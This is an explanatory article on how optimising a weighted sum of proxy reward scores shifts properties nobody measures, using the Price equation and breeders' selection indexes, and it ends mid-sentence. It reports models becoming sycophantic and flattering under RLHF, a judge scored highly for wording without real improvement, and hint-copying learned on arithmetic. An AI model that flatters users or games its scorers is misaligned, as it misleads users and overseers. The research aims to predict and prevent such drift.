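# How optimising a weighted sum of proxy rewards shifts properties that are not measured

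## What does it mean to optimise a weighted sum of imperfect scores?

Developers often train a language model, or choose among its answers, using a sum of several scores, each a proxy for something they value. Suppose a developer gives every answer one score that predicts how much human raters would approve of it and another from a fact-checker. She trains the model to increase the sum, and both scores rise as she hoped. Some weeks later, a colleague reads a few hundred answers and notices that the model's candour has changed since before training, although nobody scored it or decided to change it. Candour here means how readily the model admits doubt or tells a user that a plan is bad.

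The two scores are the *components*, and their weighted sum is the *composite reward*, I. The *true objective*, V, is what the developer wants, including the things she has no score for. Candour is an *unmeasured property*, U, a feature of answers that is not part of any component. A property's *drift* is the change in its average caused by optimising I. Much of the mathematics comes from genetics, because animal breeders met the same problem long before AI developers did. Breeders rank animals on a weighted sum of traits, called the selection index, and traits outside the index change as well.

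### Where a score comes from

A program can check some facts against a reference. It has no such test for approval, so developers learn that score from people. Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, of his course on post-training (the stages that follow a language model's first training on raw text), sets out the usual recipe. Raters see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The developer takes a language model, adds a final layer that outputs one number r for any answer, and adjusts the network until its numbers predict the raters' picks. The result is a *reward model*. The link between numbers and picks is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952:

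P(raters prefer answer i to answer j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_i − r_j)))

If two answers have equal scores, each has a predicted 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of one point raises that chance to 73%, and a lead of two points raises it to 88%. The predictions depend only on the difference between scores, so adding ten to every score changes nothing, and the score has no natural zero. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) similarly points out that a proxy that is wrong by the same constant on every answer still ranks the answers exactly as the true reward would. An error does harm only if it varies from answer to answer.

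Such errors are hard to avoid because a rater's choice reflects many factors. In *Lecture 8*, Lambert lists helpfulness, honesty, tone, format, length and taste, as well as the rater's psychology and culture and the interface. The reward model compresses all of these into one number. The RLHF Book, the course textbook, describes the signal as "at best a proxy objective".

### Why developers add scores, and who picks the weights

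When one learned score blurs many qualities together, an obvious response is to score separately the ones we can name. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on the large language model of the same name, divides the goals of general training into basic correctness, emotional intelligence and quality on the specific task. The training also combines several kinds of scorer, because each fails in its own way. Hand-written rules are precise but cover only what a rule can express. Learned reward models give steady signals but are easier to exploit. Language models acting as judges are harder to exploit but noisier.

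The simplest way to get from several scores to one is to add them. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's account of training with reinforcement learning, includes a reward of this form: correctness with a weight of 1, plus a weighted bonus for grounding, minus weighted penalties for cost, redundancy and actions. Every term pays out whether or not the answer is correct. With two components the formula is

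I = w_A·A + w_F·F

where A is approval, F is the fact-check score, and w_A and w_F are the weights. A sum like this commits the developer to a fixed rate of exchange. If w_F is twice w_A, one point of factual accuracy is worth two points of approval, and it is worth that everywhere, in an answer about drug doses as much as in one about films. The makers of *GLM-5* treat correctness as a prerequisite for everything else. A plain sum can't express a prerequisite, since enough charm will always buy back an error.

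The developer chooses the weights. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a post about an update that made its GPT-4o model noticeably more flattering, OpenAI acknowledges that the set of reward signals "and their relative weighting" shapes the behaviour that training produces. The company wants to know whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and in line with its Model Spec (its published account of how its models should behave), and whether users like them. The post does not give the weights.

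Academic groups say more about how they choose their weights. *CAREAgent* (2026), on a system that generates clinical orders, weights the scores for format, reasoning and answer 1:3:6. Its developers compared this with 1:1:1 and 1:6:3 on three datasets, and 1:3:6 did best on all of them, by between 0.8 and 4.2 points of F1 (an accuracy measure that counts both missed and spurious items). *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) divides each score by its typical spread on about 5% of the training data, then doubles the weight of the score for staying on topic, a factor the researchers tuned on held-out examples. Both procedures are sensible, but the researchers judged the weights by results they could measure, so these checks can't detect changes in properties they didn't measure.

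It also matters when developers choose the weights. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) points out that training commits them to one set of weights, whereas with a system that ranks finished answers, they can choose the weights at deployment. Developers use both approaches.

### Two ways of optimising

The ranking approach, *best-of-n*, leaves the model unchanged. The developer draws n answers to a prompt from the model, computes I for each and returns the one with the highest I.

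Reinforcement learning does change it. The model writes answers, the composite reward scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Because the reward is only a proxy, developers have usually added a cost for straying from the *reference policy*, the model as it was before optimisation ("policy" is the field's word for a model considered as a rule for producing outputs). This cost is the *KL penalty*, after the Kullback-Leibler divergence, and the training procedure then maximises

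average of I − β × KL(trained model ‖ reference policy)

The divergence is the average, over answers sampled from the trained model, of the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's probability under the trained model and its probability under the reference policy. It is zero when the two models behave identically. The number β sets how strongly the objective penalises divergence.

Lambert's *Lecture 10* derives the best solution to this problem, which multiplies each answer's probability under the reference policy by e^(I/β) and then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. With β at 1, if one answer scores a point above another, its probability relative to the other rises by a factor of 2.7. With β at 0.5, the factor is 7.4. Doubling every weight therefore has the same effect as halving β. In best-of-n, doubling every weight has no effect, because the ranking stays the same. Under either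 method, the ratio between the weights determines what the optimiser favours. Their overall size matters only in reinforcement learning, where it determines how strongly the optimiser favours higher scores.

Best-of-n also moves the output away from the reference policy. Researchers have long put this distance at log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 0.6 for n = 4 and 1.8 for n = 16. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) showed that the gap between the exact distance and this formula can be arbitrarily large. For example, if a model always gives the same answer, the best of sixteen is that same answer and the distance is zero. The formula still holds as an upper bound, which is how Wahi uses it. He also notes that best-of-n can return only what the original model already writes occasionally, so a rare exploit has to appear among the n draws, while training can make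 an extremely unlikely behaviour common.

The KL penalty is falling out of use for models that carry out long tasks with tools. Lambert reports that the recipes for GLM-5 and Moonshot AI's recent Kimi models omit it. His own group found that a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and settled on no penalty (β = 0). He defends the trend by arguing that rewards a program can verify are much less prone than learned reward models to overoptimisation, where the proxy keeps rising while the true objective falls. He adds that reinforcement learning tends to find solutions close to the starting model even without a penalty. His point about verification is a good one for a unit test or an arithmetic answer, but it doesn't extend to a learned approval score in the same total.

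### Mean, variance, covariance, correlation

To work out how an unscored property might change, we need four quantities from elementary statistics. Suppose a developer has four answers with approval scores of 2, 4, 6 and 8, and someone has also rated the answers' candour, in the same order, at 8, 4, 2 and 6.

The *mean* is the ordinary average, which is 5 for both lists. The *variance* measures spread and is the average of the squared differences between each score and the mean. For approval, the differences are −3, −1, 1 and 3, so the variance is (9 + 1 + 1 + 9) / 4 = 5. Candour has the same four values in a different order, so its variance is also 5. The *standard deviation* is the square root of the variance, here about 2.2, and is roughly how far a typical score is from the mean.

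*Covariance* measures whether two properties rise and fall together. To calculate it, we multiply each answer's distance from the mean on approval by its distance from the mean on candour, then average the products. The approval distances are −3, −1, 1 and 3, and the candour distances are 3, −1, −3 and 1, so the products are −9, 1, −3 and 3, and their average is −2. The minus sign means that answers above average on approval tend to be below average on candour. This is only a tendency, since the most approved of these four answers is more candid than average.

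The size of a covariance depends on the units of the scores. Dividing it by both standard deviations removes the units and gives the *correlation*, which always lies between −1 and 1. Here it is −2/5, or −0.4. When both properties have variance 1, the covariance and the correlation are equal.

The standard deviation is also the unit for *selection pressure*, which is how strongly an optimiser favours high-scoring outputs. For best-of-n, it is how many standard deviations above the mean the highest score is expected to be. If scores follow a bell curve, the pressure is 1.03 for the best of 4, 1.77 for the best of 16 and 2.51 for the best of 100, so each extra sample adds less pressure than the one before.

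### Three faults that are easy to confuse

Even with the right components, a developer can get the weights wrong. *Misweighting* means using any weights other than those that would raise the true objective most.

A component can also measure its target badly. Wahi describes a production system for finding defects in which a revised prompt raised the pass rate for "rationale alignment", as judged by a language model, from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt had introduced wording that the judge scored highly, but the system's precision at finding defects did not change. The reward in *What Broke & Why* could have a similar problem, because the software passed the reward function only the transcript and the reference answer, and the developers had to reconstruct grounding, cost and redundancy from the transcript.

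The developer may also value a property that no component measures, as with candour in the opening case. Wahi groups omission and bad measurement together as proxy error. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) uses another set of categories.

The distinction matters in practice because some of these errors are much harder to fix than others. A developer who measures a property badly needs a better scorer. One who omits a property needs a new scorer, and for some properties nobody knows how to build one. Fixing a wrong weight only requires changing one number, provided the developer knows what that number should be.

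Misweighting is fairly easy to correct when the sum includes everything the developer values. If she valued only approval and accuracy, and valued them equally, she should weight them equally. But if she also values candour and the sum omits it, equal weights may be wrong, because optimising for approval or accuracy may also raise or lower candour. The subject here is how to choose weights for the measured properties when a property the developer values is not measured.

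### A running example

The following example uses numbers invented to make the arithmetic easy to follow. Approval A, the fact-check score F and candour U each have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 under the reference policy, so one unit of any of them is one standard deviation. The table gives the variances on the diagonal and the covariances elsewhere.

| | Approval (A) | Fact-check score (F) | Candour (U) |
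|---|---|---|---|
| Approval (A) | 1 | 0.2 | −0.4 |
| Fact-check score (F) | 0.2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Candour (U) | −0.4 | 0.5 | 1 |

Answers that raters like are slightly more accurate than average and noticeably less candid, while accurate answers tend to be candid. The correlations with candour, −0.4 for approval and 0.5 for accuracy, restrict the correlation between approval and accuracy to between about −0.99 and 0.59. The three correlations are compatible because the one between approval and accuracy is within that range.

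The developer values all three properties equally, so the true objective is

V = A + F + U

She can compute A and F for every answer. She could at best rate candour by hand on a small sample, and those ratings are not used in any score. The example assumes that A and F measure exactly what she values under those names, so the only remaining sources of error are the omission of U and any misweighting she introduces. In the opening case she added the scores, so w_A and w_F are both 1 and I = A + F. She can choose other weights, but she controls no other part of the sum.

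## How far does a property that nobody scores move?

An unmeasured property moves with the composite reward to the extent that the two are correlated among the answers the model already writes. In the simplest case, each unit of selection pressure moves the property by that correlation, in units of the property's standard deviation. If candour's correlation with the reward is −0.12, candour falls by 0.12 standard deviations per unit of pressure. Some steps in the derivation hold for any kind of training, but others rest on assumptions that real training can break.

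### Reweighting a fixed set of answers

The four answers from the earlier example have approval scores of 2, 4, 6 and 8 and candour ratings of 8, 4, 2 and 6. Suppose the model writes each of them a quarter of the time, and training changes the probabilities to 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. Average approval rises from 5 to 6. Average candour falls from 5 to 0.1 × 8 + 0.2 × 4 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.4 × 6 = 4.6, a drift of −0.4.

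A covariance gives the same number. Divide each answer's new probability by its old one and call the result the reweighting factor, ω. Here the factors are 0.4, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.6. Their average under the old probabilities is 1, as it must be if the new probabilities sum to one. Their distances from that average are −0.6, −0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, and the candour distances are 3, −1, −3 and 1. The products are −1.8, 0.2, −0.6 and 0.6, which average −0.4. In general, with every average on the right taken under the old probabilities,

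change in mean U = mean(ωU) − mean(U) = mean(ωU) − mean(ω) × mean(U) = Cov(ω, U)

Nothing here depends on why the probabilities changed. The equation holds for reinforcement learning, for best-of-n and for a training run with a bug in it. It does require that the old model could have written whatever the new one writes, which is rarely a problem, since language models give almost every string some tiny probability. It also requires that each answer's U stays the same. If U itself changes by ΔU, a further term appears:

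change in mean U = Cov(ω, U) + mean(ω × ΔU)

This is the Price equation, which George Price published in 1970 to describe evolution. The covariance is the *selection term*, and the rest is the *transmission term*. *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* (Frank, 2012) derives the equation in much the same way. It treats transmission as a remainder, which covers every difference between descendants and their ancestors that isn't due to some ancestors leaving more descendants than others.

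The transmission term is zero for candour as a reader judges it from the text, because the same words are equally candid whichever version of the model wrote them. It can be nonzero for a property of the model's internal activity, since training can change that activity without changing the words the model produces. It also becomes nonzero if the developer replaces the judge who rates candour halfway through training.

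### From reweighting to reward

The developer can compute ω only once she has the trained model. To predict drift beforehand, she needs a rule that links ω to the reward. KL-penalised training supplies one, the factor e^(I/β) from its best solution. Write s for 1/β, the strength of the reward. Then

log p_s(y) = log p_0(y) + s × I(y) − log Z(s)

where p_0 is the reference policy and Z(s) is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. As s grows, log Z(s) increases at a rate equal to the current average of I. The log-probability of answer y therefore changes at the rate I(y) − mean(I), so answers that score above the current average gain and those below it lose. Multiplying by p_s(y) gives the rate at which the probability itself changes. Multiplying again by U(y) and adding up over all answers gives

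rate of change of mean U = Σ p_s(y) × (I(y) − mean I) × U(y) = Cov_s(U, I)

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove this for any bounded property in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (their β is 1/β here). They study sycophancy, a model's tendency to endorse a user's false belief. The subscript on the covariance means that it is taken over the answers of the policy at strength s. The total drift is the integral of that covariance from the reference policy to the trained one, and the covariance can change along the way. At the start it is the covariance among reference answers, which the developer can estimate from a sample.

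Covariances add, so for a composite reward

Cov(U, I) = w_A × Cov(U, A) + w_F × Cov(U, F)

Each reward component pushes candour up or down in proportion to its weight and its covariance with candour. So when the developer picks the weights, she also sets how candour drifts, even though she never scored it.

Replacing U with I turns the covariance into a variance, which can't be negative, so the average composite reward never falls as s grows. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, derives the biological counterpart, Fisher's fundamental theorem, under which average fitness can't fall if there is no mutation. A developer who watches only the composite reward will see improvement whether candour is rising or falling.

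*Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) simulates a population of models whose beliefs each have a test score and a true value. Models reproduce according to their test scores, so selection favours true value only through its correlation with those scores. When Eicher varied that correlation from 0 to 1, the final average true value went from about −0.03 to 0.40, over 50 runs per setting. The final test score stayed between roughly 0.39 and 0.43 throughout, so it gave almost no indication of the true value.

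The relevant covariance is across answers to the same prompt. Suppose medical questions tend to get candid answers that raters dislike, and questions about films get breezy answers that they enjoy. Pooling all the answers would produce a negative correlation between candour and approval, even if the two were unrelated among answers to any single question. Training can't act on that pooled correlation, because it doesn't change what people ask. Shapira and colleagues therefore compute the covariance for each prompt and then average over prompts.

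### The rule for bell curves

Shapira and colleagues give an exact formula for best-of-n that assumes nothing about the distribution of scores except that there are no ties. If q is the share of reference answers that score no higher than a given answer, the drift in U is n × Cov(U, q^(n−1)). This is hard to work with by hand. A simpler formula applies if U and I follow a joint normal distribution, the two-dimensional version of the bell curve.

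In that case, an answer that scores one point above the average on I has, on average, a U that is higher by Cov(U, I) / Var(I). At selection pressure i, the winner among n answers should score i × sd(I) points above the average. Multiplying the two gives

drift of U = i × Cov(U, I) / sd(I)

KL-penalised training leads to the same formula. With normal distributions, the covariance stays constant as s grows, so the mean of U shifts by s × Cov(U, I) and the mean of I by s × Var(I). Dividing the shift in I by the standard deviation of I gives the selection pressure, s × sd(I). Substituting this into the shift in U gives the expression above. The two methods therefore move candour equally far at equal pressure.

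In the running example, suppose the developer decides that approval matters more and sets w_A = 2 and w_F = 1. Then

Cov(U, I) = 2 × (−0.4) + 1 × 0.5 = −0.3

Var(I) = 2² + 1² + 2 × 2 × 1 × 0.2 = 5.8, so sd(I) = 2.41

drift per unit of pressure = −0.3 / 2.41 = −0.12

For the best of 16 answers, where the pressure is 1.77, candour falls by about 0.22 standard deviations, while approval rises by 1.6. The average selected answer is about as candid as an answer at the 41st percentile before selection. Someone reading a handful of answers would probably miss a change this modest. With the equal weights of the opening case, the covariance is −0.4 + 0.5 = 0.1, and candour rises slightly, by 0.06 standard deviations per unit of pressure. Candour falls only when approval has more than 1.25 times the weight of accuracy.

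### Correlation is enough

The formula gives the same drift for the same covariances, whatever causes them. Candid answers might lose approval because raters dislike hearing doubt, or because the model tends to admit doubt when its reasoning is shaky and raters dislike the shaky reasoning. Editing the doubt out of answers would raise approval only in the first case.

Breeding also changes traits that nobody selects for. In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began to breed silver foxes, choosing them only for tameness. Within a few generations the foxes also had spotted coats, floppy ears and curled tails. Breeders call such side effects *correlated responses*.

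Their calculation starts from the breeder's equation, R = h² × S. S is how far the chosen parents exceed the herd's average on the selected trait, R is how far their offspring exceed it, and h² is the heritability, the share of the trait's variance that parents reliably pass on. If the chosen cows give 1,000 litres more milk than average and h² is 0.3, their daughters should give about 300 litres more. For a second trait Y, when the breeder selects on X, the textbook formula is

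correlated response of Y = i × (genetic covariance of X and Y) / sd(X)

This is the drift formula with genetic covariance in place of observed covariance. The *genetic correlation* is that covariance divided by the two genetic standard deviations. Breeders need the genetic covariance because two traits can be correlated in a herd merely because well-fed animals do better on both, and calves don't inherit the effects of good feed. In best-of-n, the developer returns the winning answer itself, however candid it is, so the observed covariance is the right one.

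### Where the analogy with breeding fails

Gradient training differs from breeding in a more awkward way. A breeder who keeps one cow doesn't thereby multiply every other cow that resembles her. A language model's answers share the same parameters, so an update that makes one answer likelier also changes the probabilities of others. *Cyclical Entropy Eruption* (2026) expresses this as

rate of change of log p(answer i) = η × Σ_j A_j × ⟨g_i, g_j⟩

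Here η is the learning rate, and A_j is the *advantage* of answer j, or how much better it scored than the other sampled answers. The gradient g_j is the direction to move the parameters to make answer j more likely, and the angle brackets measure how much two such directions overlap. An answer's own reward is only one term in this sum, so a bad answer can become more likely if its gradient resembles those of good answers. The probabilities of answers to prompts outside the training set also change, although no one scored those answers.

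The equation Cov(ω, U) still holds, because it holds for any reweighting, but the step from ω to the reward fails. In the ideal solution an answer's gain depends only on its own score, whereas under gradient training it also depends on the other answers and on how the network represents them.

Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, shows how far the analogy holds. He starts from the Price equation and writes any update to a set of parameters as a force, rescaled by a matrix he calls the metric, plus bias and noise. For natural selection, the metric is the covariance matrix of the traits in the population. As the population narrows to a single set of parameters, the force becomes the ordinary gradient and some other measure of curvature replaces the covariance matrix. In Adam, a widely used optimiser, the metric comes from the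 history of recent gradients, and momentum enters as bias. The parallel concerns parameters, however, not the properties a developer measures. A breeder can find the matrix by measuring the herd, but a developer who has measured candour and approval in a sample of answers still doesn't know how optimising for one will change the other.

### The trait hitchhiking experiments

In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) tracked unscored properties through reinforcement learning and compared the measured drift with the Price equation. They call a property a hitchhiker if the reward does not target it but reweighting still amplifies or suppresses it. All their experiments use GRPO or a simplified form of it. GRPO samples a group of answers to each prompt and makes those that score above the group's average more likely.

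The researchers began with a table instead of a language model. It had 512 prompts with 16 possible actions each, or 8,192 pairs. Each pair had a hidden quality that set its chance of earning a reward, and a yes-or-no trait that did not affect the reward. The researchers varied how common the trait was and how strongly it correlated with quality. Over 2,000 updates, the reward followed the same course in every setting, but the trait became more common where good actions tended to have it and less common where they tended to lack it.

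The Price equation matches these curves exactly because, with every pair enumerated, its two sides are equal by algebra, as the appendix acknowledges, so the match is not evidence of anything. The experiment is useful because it shows that a trait can move even when it has no effect on reward. It also shows how many samples are needed to estimate the drift. With at least 64 samples per update, the estimate ended within 0.0052 of the exact figure, while with fewer samples it was off by up to 0.024.

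In the second experiment, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small language model, on arithmetic questions with four options. Except in a control condition, each prompt included a hint, which was an answer proposed by a user. The hint was right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the condition. The reward was one for a correct answer and zero otherwise. To measure sycophancy, the researchers tested the model on 512 fixed questions, using two different wrong hints in turn for each. They compared how often the model picked a wrong option when the hint named it and when the hint named another. The score is 0 for a model that ignores hints and 1 for a model that always copies them.

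After 100 updates, the models whose training hints were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint. By then, changing the hint had almost no effect on models trained with hints that were right 10% or 25% of the time, or with no hints. Each condition had three runs, and its average Price estimate finished within 0.033 of the measured change.

Unlike the trait in the table, hint-following helped to earn the reward, even though the designers scored only correctness. Copying a hint that is right half the time gives, on average, twice the score of guessing among four options, so a model that is poor at arithmetic scores higher by copying.

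Every hint in the evaluation questions is wrong, so copying it always earns zero reward. As long as the model is sometimes right, hint-following and reward have a negative covariance on these questions, and someone forecasting from that covariance would have predicted a fall in hint-following. Instead, hint-following rose almost to its maximum in three of the six conditions, because a habit learned on the training prompts carried over to the evaluation prompts. The Price estimates were still right because Soubki and colleagues used the actual reweighting. They sampled answers from the model before each update and computed how likely the same answers were after it.

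A third experiment measured features inside Qwen3.5-2B-Base by applying a *sparse autoencoder* to a middle layer. This auxiliary network separates a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. The researchers trained the model for 20 updates on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, again rewarding only correct answers. From 32,768 features, they picked five with the highest correlation with reward before training (about 0.25 to 0.27), five with the lowest (about −0.37 to −0.40) and five with almost no correlation. They trained only the layers above the measured one, so each answer's feature values stayed fixed and the transmission term was zero.

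Features positively correlated with reward generally became more active, negatively correlated ones became less active, and neutral ones mostly stayed the same. Most of the change happened in the first three to five updates, although the share of correct answers kept rising. Across single updates, the Price estimates correlated at 0.98 with independently measured changes. A feature's initial correlation with reward predicted the direction of its change fairly well, but predicted the size less well. Part of the reason may be that the researchers computed this correlation over answers to 150 questions together, so a feature could correlate with reward merely because it was active on easy questions.

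An appendix repeats the experiment with every layer in training, which reintroduces transmission. On average, transmission amounted to 2.1% of the observed change for the five features negatively correlated with reward and 55.2% for the five positively correlated ones. For one of the positively correlated features, selection raised activity by about 0.10 over the first three updates in each of three runs, but transmission lowered it by about 0.15, so the feature became less active overall. A forecast based on its correlation with reward would have wrongly predicted an increase. The reweighting factors over those updates were so uneven that 512 sampled answers carried only as much information as 6 to 12 would, but a check on fresh answers also found positive selection and negative transmission in every run.

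This complicates safety monitoring that relies on a model's internal features. The readings of a detector fitted before training can change because the model behaves differently or because it represents the same behaviour differently, and the readings alone don't show which happened.

The study is small. Its language models have at most two billion parameters and were trained for 100 updates or fewer. Each reward has a single component, so the study did not test the rule for weighted sums, though the rule follows from the algebra.

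### Is the equation only an identity?

The Price equation is true of any change in any average, so a close fit, such as a correlation of 0.98, mainly confirms that the sampling worked and is not strong support for a theory. Soubki and colleagues likewise describe the equation as a way of accounting for observed changes, and write that forecasting a training run would require further assumptions about how the policy and the traits evolve.

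Evolutionary biologists have argued about this for years. Frank recounts that Nowak and Highfield call the equation a tautology, and that van Veelen and colleagues compare it to the footballer Johan Cruyff's advice to score one goal more than your opponent. Frank accepts the word "tautology", which he believes he was the first to apply, but replies that much of mathematics consists of writing the same quantity in a more useful form. He also grants that the equation alone doesn't contain enough information to follow a population through several rounds of selection. *The Replicator-Optimization Mechanism* (2026) likewise calls the partition "an accounting correspondence, not an independent evolution law".

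The critics' objection holds for the Price equation but not for the drift law for KL-penalised training, which adds a claim that could be false, namely that training multiplies each answer's probability by e^(I/β). If the claim is roughly true, the developer can predict which way candour will start to move before she trains anything, by sampling answers from the reference policy, having people rate their candour and computing the covariance of the ratings with I. Best-of-n needs no such claim, because its selection rule is known exactly. Most of the work is in the rating, because a correlation of −0.12 is two standard errors from zero only with about 260 rated answers.

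Shapira and colleagues tested a forecast of this kind on questions in which the user states a false belief. For each question, they had a model write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. They then ran best-of-n with a different model on both groups of questions. Sycophancy increased with n where agreement had scored higher and decreased where correction had scored higher. The forecast's success did not follow mathematically from the scores, because those came from answers one model was instructed to write, while the change in sycophancy was measured in another model's ordinary answers.

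After reinforcement learning, the same model was more sycophantic on the full set of questions, even though agreement had the higher average score on only a minority of them. For a yes-or-no property, the covariance on each question is p(1 − p) times the gap in average score between answers with and without the property, where p is the share of reference answers that have it. If the gaps are equal, a question on which the model agrees half the time counts about thirteen times as much as one on which it agrees 2% of the time. So a few large gaps on questions where the model's answers are split can outweigh many small ones elsewhere.

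Average scores reliably predict which way a property will move only while the optimisation pressure is weak. Suppose half of the reference answers correct the user, and each scores 1. The other half agree with the user, and 90% of these score 0 while 10% score 5. Agreement has the lower average, 0.5, so it declines at first, and at β = 4 it is still slightly below its starting level. At β = 2 it is well above that level, because the exponential factor gives much more weight to the rare answers that score 5. Shapira and colleagues prove that such reversals can happen and find that real reward scores are skewed differently for agreeing and correcting answers.

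Evidence on gradient training comes from work on entropy, a measure of how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next words. For small updates, entropy changes by minus the covariance between each word's log-probability and the change in that log-probability. Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, found that a covariance of this kind gave the right direction of change in 42 of 44 comparisons between neighbouring checkpoints, with one run per condition and a collapsed run left out. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports only weak correlations when advantages, which are calculated from the reward, replace the actual changes. It attributes this to the theory assuming plain gradient descent when practitioners use other optimisers. The two results probably don't conflict. Covariance with the actual changes reliably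 accounts for a change in entropy after it has happened, but covariance with the reward only predicts the change, and that prediction is much more reliable for best-of-n than for a long training run.

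## Which weights would serve the true objective best?

The best weights make the composite reward predict the true objective as well as possible, and they usually differ from how much the developer values each measured property. In the running example, she values approval and accuracy equally, but accuracy should get more than three times the weight of approval because accurate answers tend to be candid and answers that win approval tend not to be.

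### Ranking answers by predicted value

Suppose the developer has several answers to one prompt and must choose one knowing only A and F for each. Let m(A, F) be the average V among all the answers the reference policy might write with those scores. A rule that uses only the scores can't distinguish between answers that share them, so the expected V of any answer she picks is m at its scores. She therefore does best by picking the answer with the highest m. This argument doesn't assume normal distributions or that V is a sum.

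The same holds for KL-penalised training. If the reward depends only on A and F, training multiplies the probabilities of all answers with the same scores by the same factor, so their average V stays at m. Of all such rewards, m gives the highest mean V after subtracting β times the divergence. The reward must match m in scale as well as ranking, because doubling a reward has the same effect as halving β, whereas best-of-n depends only on the ranking.

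Nothing guarantees that m is a weighted sum. Suppose V averages 1 for poorly rated answers, 3 for moderately rated ones and 2 for the best-rated ones, because flattery is common among them. If approval is the only component, a positive weight favours the best-rated answers and a negative weight favours the worst-rated, so no weight favours the moderately rated answers, which have the highest average V.

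Ranking by m also ignores risk. Van der Werf (2005), in *Genetic change of multiple traits*, lecture notes for animal breeders, compares two bulls with the same estimated merit. One bull's estimate comes from its own offspring and is very accurate, while the other bull's comes only from its parents. Their calves have the same expected merit, so the choice depends on the breeder's attitude to risk. A developer ranking answers about drug doses might well prefer the surer prediction, in which case she doesn't quite want to maximise the mean of V.

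### The weights of Smith and Hazel

Plant breeders met this problem in the 1930s. Early in a breeding programme, they lacked the seed to grow each line on replicated plots, which they needed to do to judge its genetic value reliably. They selected on visible signs instead, such as large ears for yield or flinty grain for protein, without knowing how much weight to give each sign. Smith (1936) looked for the combination of visible characters that best indicates genetic value. He borrowed his method from the statistician Ronald Fisher, whose discriminant function combined several measurements to tell species apart. Hazel (1943), in *The genetic basis for constructing selection indexes*, extended Smith's method to choosing the parents of the next generation. In Hazel's version, V is the sum of an animal's breeding values for several traits, each multiplied by its economic value.

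The weights follow from the drift formula. Write c_A and c_F for the covariances of the two components with V, and b_A and b_F for the weights we are looking for. Then

drift of V per unit of pressure = Cov(V, I) / sd(I) = (b_A × c_A + b_F × c_F) / sd(I)

A small increase in b_A raises the numerator in proportion to c_A, but it also raises the variance of I in proportion to Cov(A, I). The same is true of b_F. At the best weights neither change helps, which requires c_A / Cov(A, I) to equal c_F / Cov(F, I). Only the ratio of the weights matters for this, so we can choose their scale to make both fractions equal to 1:

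b_A × Var(A) + b_F × Cov(A, F) = c_A

b_A × Cov(A, F) + b_F × Var(F) = c_F

In matrix form this is Pb = c, so

b = P⁻¹c

where P is the covariance matrix of the components. Van der Werf reaches the same equation through multiple regression, the standard way to predict one quantity from several others. If A, F and V follow a joint normal distribution, the regression gives m exactly, apart from a constant that doesn't affect the ranking. Otherwise it gives the weighted sum that correlates most strongly with V.

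For the running example, with V = A + F + U,

c_A = 1 + 0.2 − 0.4 = 0.8

c_F = 0.2 + 1 + 0.5 = 1.7

If approval and accuracy were uncorrelated, these would already be the best weights. Because they have a correlation of 0.2, using 0.8 and 1.7 would count some of the same information twice. Part of approval's covariance with V, 0.2 × 1.7 = 0.34, reflects accuracy, and 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 of accuracy's covariance reflects approval. Subtracting these leaves 0.46 and 1.54, and dividing both by 1 − 0.2² = 0.96 gives

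b_A = 0.48, b_F = 1.60

The ratio is about 1 to 3.3. The table shows how far each property moves per unit of selection pressure under the opening case's equal weights and under the best weights.

| | Equal weights (1 and 1) | Best weights (0.48 and 1.60) |
|---|---|---|
| Approval (A) | 0.77 | 0.45 |
| Fact-check score (F) | 0.77 | 0.96 |
| Candour (U) | 0.06 | 0.35 |
| True objective (V) | 1.61 | 1.76 |

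With the best weights, the developer gets somewhat less approval, more accuracy and much more candour, even though she still measures only A and F.

### Why the weights differ from the values

Van der Werf recommends explaining the index to farmers in two steps. The first is to estimate every trait they value, using all the available measurements for each estimate. The second is to multiply each estimate by the trait's economic value and add up the results, which gives the same index.

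In the running example A and F need no estimating. For candour, regression on the two scores gives −0.52A + 0.60F. Adding the three with equal values gives

A + F + (−0.52A + 0.60F) = 0.48A + 1.60F

The developer's values are therefore the right weights for the sum, provided that it also includes a prediction of candour. If she applies them only to the two measured scores, she is in effect predicting the same candour for every answer, which would be reasonable if candour were uncorrelated with both scores.

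The correction can be larger than the value she places on approval. If she valued candour twice as much as either of the other properties, the weight on approval would be 1 − 2 × 0.52 = −0.04. She would slightly penalise approval even though she wants more of it, because well-liked answers are usually less candid and she values the lost candour more than the approval.

Here A and F together account for 51% of the variance in candour, and even with the best weights, selection on them can't act on the rest. Cattle breeders have a similar difficulty with feed intake, which can matter a great deal economically but is hard to measure. Van der Werf explains that estimates based on little information hardly differ from one animal to the next, so the trait changes slowly however high its economic value.

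The formula also accounts for measurement error. Suppose the fact-checker is unreliable and adds random error with a variance of 1, which doubles the variance of its score, F. The covariances with V stay at 0.8 and 1.7, but the best weights become 0.64 and 0.79. They are now close to equal, although the developer's values haven't changed, because a noisier score predicts V less well.

### What the formula assumes

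The Smith-Hazel weights are the best possible only under several conditions:

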